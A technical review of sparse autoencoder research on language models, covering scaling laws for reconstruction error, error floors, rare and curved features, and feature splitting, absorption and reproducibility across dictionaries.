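The most informative of the four laws includes both width and sparsity. For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. It looks complicated, but once k is fixed it reduces to the ordinary form, A·n^(−b) + e:

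- A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)
- b = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
- e = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32, whose natural logarithm is 3.466, A is exp(0.401) = 1.49, the exponent b is 0.017 + 0.146 = 0.163, and the floor e is exp(−1.615) = 0.199. With 1 million latents (2^20), the first term is 1.49 × 1,048,576^(−0.163), or about 0.157, and the total error is 0.356. With 16 million (2^24), the first term is 0.100 and the total is 0.299.

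Repeating these steps for two other values of k gives the rest of this table. All the values in it are calculated from the published coefficients rather than measured.

| Active latents (k) | Width exponent | Floor | Error at 1M latents | Error at 16M latents | Widening that halves the part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.356 | 0.299 | about 70 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.277 | 0.231 | about 23 times |
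| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.221 | 0.187 | about 12 times |

At k = 32, using 16 times as many latents lowers the total error by only 16%. At 16 million latents, two-thirds of the error is a floor that adding more latents can't reduce. A billion latents would bring the total error down to about 0.25.

Letting more latents fire on each token lowers the predicted error much more than adding latents does. An SAE with 1 million latents and k = 128 has a lower predicted error than one with 16 million and k = 32. To match it at k = 32, a dictionary would need about 76 million latents. Width also becomes more useful as k rises, because a negative γ makes the exponent grow with k. But raising k from 32 to 128 gives every token a description with four times as many parts, so the lower error is a smaller improvement than it looks.

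The predictions for 1 million latents and above, the widths that matter most, need some caution. They appear to be extrapolations, because the width axis in OpenAI's plot of the joint law stops short of a million. OpenAI's 16M SAE can't be used to check them, because Gao and colleagues left it out of the L(N) series as unconverged.

The floor is even less certain. Gao and colleagues were initially unsure whether to expect one at all, but adding it substantially improved the fits for both L(C) and L(N), so the bend in the data seems real. However, L(C) has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law has one of 0.157 even at k = 512. An SAE whose training stops early can't have a lower error than the best one achievable by training to convergence, so the two floors can't both be right for the same values of k, and neither should be taken as a measured limit.

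The law also holds only for small k. As k approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream, reconstruction becomes trivial, since that many independent directions can reproduce any activation exactly. The formula has no term for this, so it would predict an error floor above zero at any k.

### Larger subject models

All the figures so far are for GPT-4 at one layer. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with k = 32 on a family of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup, spanning about six orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error. Scaling exponents were also worse for larger models, so doubling the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error.

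This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep up with frontier models by widening the dictionary at a fixed k. A gap in width that grows with the subject model would already take a lot of compute to close, and a worse exponent increases that amount. Holding k at 32 may exaggerate the problem, though. If a larger model represents more features per token on average, 32 latents will cover less of its activity, and some of the extra error will come from the limit on k. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and OpenAI published no formula for how the exponent changes with the size of the subject model.

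### Do the laws hold elsewhere?

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for text embeddings, which represent a whole document as one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of about 425,000 astrophysics and computer science papers. With k between 16 and 128, error fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.12 to 0.18. The exponent rose with k, as it does in OpenAI's joint law, which gives 0.133 at k = 16 and 0.221 at k = 128. Error also fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.11 to 0.16.

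The fits were close, with R-squared values above 0.93, but they covered a narrow range of dictionary widths. The dictionaries had two to nine times as many latents as the embedding had dimensions, or about 3,000 to 14,000 latents. Over a factor of 4.5 in width, many smooth curves look like a power law. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't include a floor in their fits, and one would be hard to detect over such a short range. Their results support the general pattern, including the effect of k, but provide little evidence about dictionaries a thousand times wider.

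*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison. It measured the error of 844 SAEs from the first Gemma Scope release, covering the residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of the 9B model. It then fitted a version of OpenAI's joint law, without its floor, to each layer separately.

The exponent varied with depth. At k = 50, it started high near the input, fell to a low point in the middle layers, rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through, and dropped again towards the end. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the SAE with 131,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000. A law fitted at one layer is therefore a poor guide to another, and it may matter that OpenAI fitted its law at the relative depth where the Gemma exponents peaked. Zaher and colleagues link the variation in exponent to the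 geometry of the activations. In the 9B model, one measure of how curved the activations are accounts for 93% of the differences between layers.

They also report that the peak comes within about 0.03 of OpenAI's exponent at k = 50, which is 0.181. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's describes only the part of the error above a floor, while the Gemma exponent describes the total error. At k = 50, OpenAI's joint law gives a total error of 0.480 with 16,384 latents and 0.390 with 131,072, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.10. The Gemma peak is noticeably steeper, at roughly 0.15. That would fit with OpenAI's finding that larger subject models have worse exponents, but the SAEs also had different activation functions and training budgets, so the cause isn't clear.

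Most of the Gemma layers have SAEs at only two widths, which is enough to measure a slope but not to show whether the points lie on a power law or whether there is a floor. Three layers in each model have SAEs at up to seven widths, and Zaher and colleagues fitted the full formula to those. At the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent was between 0.12 and 0.23 when fitted without a floor, and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one.

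Whether the fitted curve includes a floor makes a large difference to forecasts of how much a larger dictionary would help. With an exponent of 0.12 and no floor, halving the total error takes about 320 times the width. With an exponent of 0.39 and a floor, six times the width halves the part of the error above the floor, after which little is left to gain. Both formulas can fit a limited range of widths reasonably well. The version with a floor scored best on a standard statistical criterion at five of the six layers, compared with three other formulas that also allow the curve to bend.

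Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed data points that no version of the law could produce, such as those where error rose with width. They kept 91% of the points, and most of the removed ones came from the two widest dictionaries, with about 524,000 and 1 million latents. Those SAEs were probably furthest from convergence, because their training budgets had not grown in proportion to their width. Removing these points is defensible for estimating the law's coefficients, but it leaves out the data most relevant to testing whether the law holds at large widths.

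In several settings, adding latents to an SAE has usually reduced reconstruction error, with diminishing returns, and the benefit has generally been larger when more latents can fire at once. The coefficients have not carried over from one setting to another, so a team planning a new SAE would still have to fit a curve for its own model and layer.

### Error and the number of features

None of these formulas gives the number of features an SAE has found, and that number need not grow in proportion to width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why. The model assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and that the error on a feature with m latents is proportional to m^−b. The SAE distributes its n latents among features to minimise the total error.

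If b is smaller than a, extra latents tend to accumulate on the common features, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, a dictionary 16 times as wide would cover 8 times as many features. The average number of latents per feature would double, and the error would keep falling smoothly.

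## Why does the reconstruction error level off, and which features are missed?

Even a very wide dictionary can leave out concepts that the subject model knows. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but they could find latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34M SAE.

The error that remains in wide SAEs may come from rare concepts like these, from noise in the activations, or from curved features, which a few straight directions can't capture.

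### Rare concepts

To look for a concept's latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether it singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. This procedure misses a latent that ranks below fifth or that Sonnet describes badly, so the true coverage may be somewhat above 60%.

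The threshold described earlier, a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, comes from a search for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The curves of coverage against frequency for the three SAEs nearly coincided after each was rescaled by its SAE's number of live latents.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is connected to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If that frequency is c/i and n live latents represent the n most common concepts, the rarest concept with a latent has a frequency of c/n. This matches the observed threshold if c is a little below 1.

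Under this relation, no width makes a dictionary complete, because concepts ten times rarer always need ten times as many live latents. A concept that appears ten times in a trillion tokens would need 100 billion live latents. Even the billion-latent dictionary mentioned earlier would have 20 trillion weights if the residual stream had 10,000 dimensions.

A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The coverage figures measure only which concepts have a dedicated latent, so the SAE may lose less information than they suggest.

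It is also unclear whether the SAE learns a concept because of how often it appears in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's, since the two were very similar. If the SAE's text matters, researchers could find a rare concept by training the SAE on documents that mention it often, which would take much less compute than training a wider dictionary.

### How latents divide among features

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, sets out the capacity-allocation model behind the previous section's coverage formula. The model reduces SAE training to dividing latents among features by assuming that each latent fires for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice, but together they make the total loss a sum of the features' individual losses, each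 weighted by how often the feature occurs.

The simplest case is a feature that is either on or off. Without a latent, it adds 1 to the loss each time it appears. With one latent, it adds only the sparsity penalty, and a second latent does not reduce the loss further. The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the n most common features. If feature frequencies are proportional to i^−(1+a), as before, the loss from features without latents falls as n^−a.

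This power law has no floor, but the loss could appear to level off if the exponent a is small. With a = 0.1, halving the loss from the missing features would take about 1,000 times as many latents.

It is harder to estimate how many latents an autoencoder will use for a feature with several dimensions. A feature for the day of the week, for example, might form a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers have found circular representations in the open models Mistral and Llama. Michaud and colleagues call this kind of feature a feature manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or the equivalent in more dimensions.

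Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly. But a point halfway between up and right needs two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, which gives an L1 penalty of 1.41. A fifth latent in that direction could rebuild that point by itself at a strength of 1. Extra latents therefore keep lowering the loss even after the reconstruction is perfect. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the loss stopped improving only after dozens of latents.

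The coverage formula assumes that the loss on a feature with m latents is proportional to m^−b. In the best allocation, adding a latent to any feature must reduce the total loss by the same amount, because otherwise moving a latent between features would lower the loss. Adding a latent to feature i reduces the loss by about b·pᵢ·mᵢ^−(1+b), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency. Since pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+a), these reductions are equal when mᵢ is proportional to i^−g, with g = (1+a)/(1+b).

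- If b is larger than a, then g is below 1 and the number of covered features grows in proportion to n.
- If b is smaller than a, then g is above 1 and the sum of i^−g converges. The most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, and coverage grows only as n^(1/g), which is the earlier formula.

A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and a was 0.5. When b was far below a, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because the other 97 million or so latents had gone to the manifold.

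A calculation with b = 0.05 gives about the same split. If the most common feature has a frequency of 1, adding a latent to the 97 million already assigned to it reduces the error by 0.05 × 97,000,000^−1.05, or about 2 in 10 billion. The 3-millionth feature has a frequency of 3,000,000^−1.5, which is also about 2 in 10 billion. The next latent therefore reduces the error by about as much on the manifold as on a new feature.

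### Does this happen in real SAEs?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows a or b for a real language model. They estimated b by training SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, b was about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

However, every point on a hollow sphere has the same strength. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each end of each axis. This is likely because the encoder can no longer select by direction alone. A latent responds equally to an activation of strength 2 at 60 degrees to its direction and an activation of strength 1 along it. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the problem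 arising in practice.

Their estimate of a is less convincing. They sorted the latents of a few Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred that a is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+a), which would put a between about −0.43 and −0.26. Since b is positive, it would then be larger than a, and coverage would keep up with width. The measurement can't establish whether b is larger than a, though, because latents that split a common feature would each fire less often than the feature does, which would flatten the curve.

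They also looked for crowding directly, since many latents on one low-dimensional manifold should point in almost the same direction. In SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found no large group of near-identical latents. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, which had 262,000 latents, those neighbours were all dead. The values of a and b used above would put about 85% of that SAE's latents on one manifold, so crowding that severe on a low-dimensional feature seems unlikely there. Crowding on a high-dimensional manifold would be harder to detect because neighbouring latents are farther apart.

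### The error that width does not reduce

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the leftover error itself, using "dark matter" to mean the variance in the activations that an SAE fails to explain. They tried to predict each SAE's error vector from the original activation with a linear map, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

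If an SAE had no latents for a set of directions, its error would be the part of the activation in those directions, and a fixed matrix could calculate it. Being able to predict the error with a linear map therefore suggests that the SAE has missed some linear structure. Such maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, with lower values for wider SAEs. Predicting only the squared length of the error was easier, with 70% to 95% of the variance explained.

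Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of an activation that neither the SAE nor the linear map can account for. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, this error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries widened at a fixed L0. Almost all the improvement from extra width came from a reduction in the linearly predictable error. Letting more latents fire per token did reduce the nonlinear error.

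The nonlinear part of the error also seems to contain fewer ordinary features that the original SAE lacked a latent for. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part separately, and the one trained on the nonlinear part had higher reconstruction error and less interpretable latents than the one trained on the linear part.

A weak encoder could also cause nonlinear error by choosing the wrong latents or strengths, even with a good dictionary. "Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best sparse combination. This barely reduced the nonlinear error. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model reduced it more.

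Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different widths token by token, and found that the larger ones mostly failed on the same tokens as the smaller ones. This counts slightly against the idea that rare concepts make up all of the error. If it were true, a wider SAE should improve most on tokens whose concepts have just gained a latent, which would change the ranking of tokens by error. But some of the agreement could come from tokens with large activations, which tend to have large errors at any width.

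The evidence that nonlinear error stays constant comes from two middle layers and from SAEs with up to about a million latents, the widest in the first Gemma Scope release. Engels and colleagues hypothesize that it also stays constant at larger widths. If so, some linear error would remain even in a very wide SAE, because the floor they fitted to the total error is higher than the nonlinear error.

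### How much the errors matter to the model

If an SAE left out only noise, it would miss nothing of interest. One way to check this is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small compared this change with the change caused by moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

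In the residual stream, the SAE's errors changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random ones, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The residual-stream ratio stayed above 2 when the experimenter replaced only one token's activation, so errors building up over a passage weren't the only cause.

How strongly this suggests that SAEs make unusually damaging errors depends on what the errors are compared with. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up work by Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee found no such gap when the random change was in the direction of the difference between two real activations. A purely random change probably lies mostly in directions along which the model's activations hardly vary, and the later layers may be insensitive to it.

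So SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as other changes in directions that the model uses. This is still evidence against the idea that the whole error is noise the model ignores. Engels and colleagues also tested the two parts of the error separately, and each increased the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is no safer to discard than the rest. This doesn't prove that the nonlinear part carries information, since noise in a sensitive direction would also increase the loss.

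### Curved features

Zaher and colleagues propose that the error levels off because the activations lie on curved surfaces. They describe each layer's activations mainly by the surface's intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from an activation and stay on the surface. Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat approximation.

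With k latents active, an SAE can only produce points in a flat space of at most k dimensions. A flat space can touch a curved surface at one point, but the gap between them grows with the square of the distance from that point. To a first approximation, a surface with d dimensions can bend into up to d(d+1)/2 further directions. The active latents can cover the surface and its bends if k is at least d + d(d+1)/2, but some error may remain if k is smaller.

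In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together across layers. To vary them independently, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, each with an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 16. They trained TopK SAEs on each manifold, with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. At this k, curvature should leave an error only when the intrinsic dimension is at least 7, so they analyzed only the 113 curved manifolds that met this condition.

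| Share of variation explained | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error with 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determined the rate of improvement, and curvature mainly determined the error that remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 exactly flat manifolds almost perfectly, as expected, because they had more active latents than the manifolds had dimensions. The experiment is good evidence that curvature can cause a lasting error. But each SAE represented only one smooth manifold, whereas a real activation is thought to be the sum of many sparse features.

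Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six Gemma layers, three in each model. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. A random order would match in both models about one time in 36, so this is suggestive at best, and they treat it that way. The exponents at the three 2B layers were almost identical once the formula included a floor, so the link between curvature and the exponents in the previous section seems to be mostly a link between curvature and the floor.

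They also tested, across all the layers, whether geometry predicts the exponent better than depth does. They held out blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layer on each side. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together still explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best formula based on depth alone explained 18% in the 9B model, and in the 2B model no such formula did better than predicting the average. However, after they fitted a flexible curve in depth to all the layers, geometry explained none of the remaining variation.

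The Gemma measurements may also reflect something other than curvature. Zaher and colleagues compare each activation's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest, and record how much more of the variation a flat fit misses in the larger group. A model with many sparse, perfectly straight features could also score highly, because the larger group would include activations with different sets of active features, and those features would point in new directions.

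### Would the floor last at unlimited width?

Zaher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it would, and say that settling this for real models would take SAEs of many more widths at every layer. In an appendix, they also argue that curvature leaves an error even when the latents cover the manifold densely. This seems too strong, because as the latents become denser, the nearest one gets closer to each activation, and the gap due to curvature shrinks with the square of that distance. In principle, unlimited width should remove the error, as in the extreme case from Gao and colleagues with one latent for every possible activation.

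In practice, the difference may not matter much. If a single nearby latent reconstructs each point on a d-dimensional manifold, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of latents. The intrinsic dimension at the six Gemma layers was about 15 to 26. At d = 20, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many latents, so nobody could distinguish such a slow decline from a floor over the widths that researchers have trained.

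Noise behaves similarly. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure Gaussian noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the exponent was only about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the error requires an SAE about 34 million times as wide. All three explanations can therefore produce a curve that levels off without a strict floor, but they lead to different predictions about what a much wider SAE would contain.

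| Explanation | Error as width grows | What the new latents represent | What might help more than width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | almost flat | nothing interpretable | nothing, and little would be lost |
| Rare features | keeps falling slowly | rarer and rarer concepts | training text that is rich in those concepts |
| Curved features | falls slowly, more so at high intrinsic dimension | new positions on features that already have latents | more active latents, or dictionary elements that can bend |

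Rare features are the best supported of the three explanations, because the London test and the frequency curves show directly that SAEs miss them. They probably account for much of the error that still falls as dictionaries grow. They don't easily explain the nonlinear error, which stayed constant as SAEs gained latents and contained few interpretable features. Noise could explain why the nonlinear error stayed constant, but it doesn't easily explain why removing that error harms the model's predictions as much as its size would suggest. Curved features fit both observations, although the evidence for them in real language models is still indirect.

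Varying k, the number of active latents, would test the curvature explanation with less compute than training an SAE with a billion latents. For a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 20, the curvature argument implies that about 230 active latents are enough to cover the surface and its bends. If curvature causes the error floor, most of the floor should disappear by k = 230, whereas noise spread over thousands of dimensions would take far more active latents to reconstruct. To be useful, the test would need SAEs trained to convergence at several widths for each k, which isn't possible with the published Gemma SAEs.

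## Do larger dictionaries find a model's concepts or keep splitting them?

A wider SAE usually has latents for concepts that a narrower one missed, such as rarely mentioned chemical elements. It also tends to replace one of the narrower SAE's latents with several that are more specific, a pattern Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. If most new latents came from splitting, the error could keep falling while the SAE covered few new concepts.

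Bricken and colleagues found an early example of splitting in base64, an encoding that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64 text, their 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and their 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it fired on those containing readable text. The split between letters and digits probably reflects a real difference in what the model predicts. Neighbouring digits usually end up in the same token, so a token of digits is rarely followed by another.

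In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in the 1M SAE, two in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. The number of live latents grew about 12-fold from the smallest SAE to the largest, so the San Francisco latents multiplied almost as fast as the whole dictionary. If every concept split at that rate, hardly any latents would be left for new concepts. But not every concept can be splitting that fast, because the two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the 1M SAE.

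### A finer map or an endless one?

Bricken and colleagues explained splitting by conjecturing that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions and similar effects on the output. On this view, a small dictionary has to cover each cluster with a few latents, so it summarises the full set. The exact width would then matter less, because dictionaries of different sizes could all be accurate at different levels of detail.

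Some of their examples fit this well. A coarse latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. One of the finer latents it split into fired in machine learning text and made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The subject model evidently treats the two contexts differently, so the split is informative. But they also noticed that the splits didn't form a simple tree, because latents from one dictionary could both split and merge to form those of the next.

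Merging is harder to reconcile with the map analogy. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain it with an example of coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE could use six latents, two of which would fire for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, so that only one would fire. The larger SAE is sparser, but its latents no longer show that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour.

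Splitting may also have no natural stopping point. With ten properties that each take ten values, 100 latents would cover every value, but covering every combination would take 10 billion. On this view, no width is the right one, and a very wide dictionary would mostly list combinations.

### Why the loss rewards absorption

Ordinary splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces. Feature absorption is more misleading, because the general latent still looks correct but fails to fire in some cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

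Suppose a general feature is present on 10% of tokens and a special case of it on 2%. If each feature has its own latent that fires whenever the feature is present, the two latents add an average of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 active latents per token. Alternatively, the specific latent's decoder direction can include the general feature's direction, so that the general latent doesn't need to fire on those 2% of tokens. The average is then 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The reconstruction is the same in both cases, so a loss that rewards sparsity will favour the second, which is absorption.

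Chanin and colleagues prove that this can happen gradually. Let g and s be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the general feature and the special case, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent's encoder direction is g − δs, and the specific latent's decoder direction is s + δg. On a token with both features, the activation is g + s. The general latent fires at strength 1 − δ and the specific one at strength 1, which gives

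(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the average unweighted L1 penalty is 0.12 − 0.02δ. The penalty falls as δ increases, so gradient descent can move steadily towards full absorption.

The proof leaves out the length of the decoder columns, which SAEs with an L1 penalty normally control. Including it weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. If the penalty includes column length, as Anthropic's does, the penalty on a token with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This keeps falling as δ rises, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at full absorption (δ = 1), where the specific latent's column has length √2. The average penalty drops from 0.12 to about 0.108, compared with 0.10 when column length is left out.

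Absorption can also occur when an SAE has enough latents for every feature. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features. If the general feature's strength varied, its latent sometimes still fired when both features were present, but only weakly. In one example, the latent's activation was 0.22 when the general feature was at full strength and zero when the feature's strength fell to 0.75.

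### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues used first letters to look for absorption in language models because they could check the first letter of every token. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to labelled activations) and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar.

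In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe for words starting with S classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

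They then removed latents one at a time to see which affected the model's answer. For "short", removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other. When they first deleted the probe's direction from that latent, removing it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had taken over representing the first letter, at least for this word.

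The absorption rate is based on this procedure. The first step is to find the main latent for a letter, or several latents if the letter has split, for instance into upper and lower case. The next step is to find words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of those latents. Such a word counts as absorption if one latent affects the answer much more than any other and its direction is slightly aligned with the probe. The rate is the number of these absorption cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

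Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents per token. Both trends fit the explanation above, because a wider SAE has more specific latents that can absorb a general feature, and saving an activation matters more when fewer latents can fire. When more latents could fire, first-letter latents fired on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones.

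The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. But the task may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word implies its first letter. The comparison of widths covers only SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so it doesn't establish how much worse absorption becomes in SAEs with millions of latents.

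An SAE that absorbs a feature can reconstruct activations equally well with fewer active latents, or better with the same number. Part of the improvement from extra width in the scaling laws could therefore come from absorption, which makes latents less reliable as detectors.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To distinguish splitting from discovery, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent probably duplicates information already in the smaller SAE, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Reconstruction latents can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

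Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one were novel, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 were similar to latents in the smaller dictionary. Most of the capacity added at this step therefore seems to have gone to new information.

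The cutoff may make the count of novel latents too high. A latent that blends two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each, but one that blends three has only 0.58, so it would count as novel even if it added nothing. Still, latents below the cutoff tended to improve the reconstruction when Leask and colleagues added them one at a time, which suggests that many were new.

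Adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones gradually expanded an SAE from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, swapping groups usually lowered it, and both improved reconstruction on average. Larger dictionaries therefore both find new concepts and split existing ones. The experiments covered GPT-2 SAEs with up to 98,304 latents and two Gemma SAEs, so the balance between finding and splitting could differ at the widths Anthropic and OpenAI used.

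### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken into smaller parts). The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. To test whether latents were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, treating each direction as an activation to reconstruct. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction.

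The meta-SAE split the Albert Einstein latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. It split an Android latent into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so the larger dictionary seems to contain combinations of what a smaller one represents separately.

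Absorption would produce the same pattern. If a feature for scientists is always present when Einstein is named, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the scientist direction to the Einstein latent. "Starts with E" is the kind of feature that the first-letter test found inside more specific latents. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be error or something specific to each latent, so the experiment doesn't show that the Einstein latent is only the sum of its parts.

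### The same data with a different seed

A canonical set should also come out the same if training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets those weights. Because the order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents across SAEs with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, then checked whether both pairings gave a latent the same partner.

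SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. Smaller SAEs and SAEs trained on smaller models tended to share more. This may be because there are few sensible ways to represent San Francisco with one latent but many ways to divide it among eleven. Bricken and colleagues found fairly close matches between two transformers, which is less surprising given that their dictionary had only 4,096 latents and several latents could share the same match.

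More training data makes latents more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the figures for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree. "Close match" also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both directions. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each token.

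| SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
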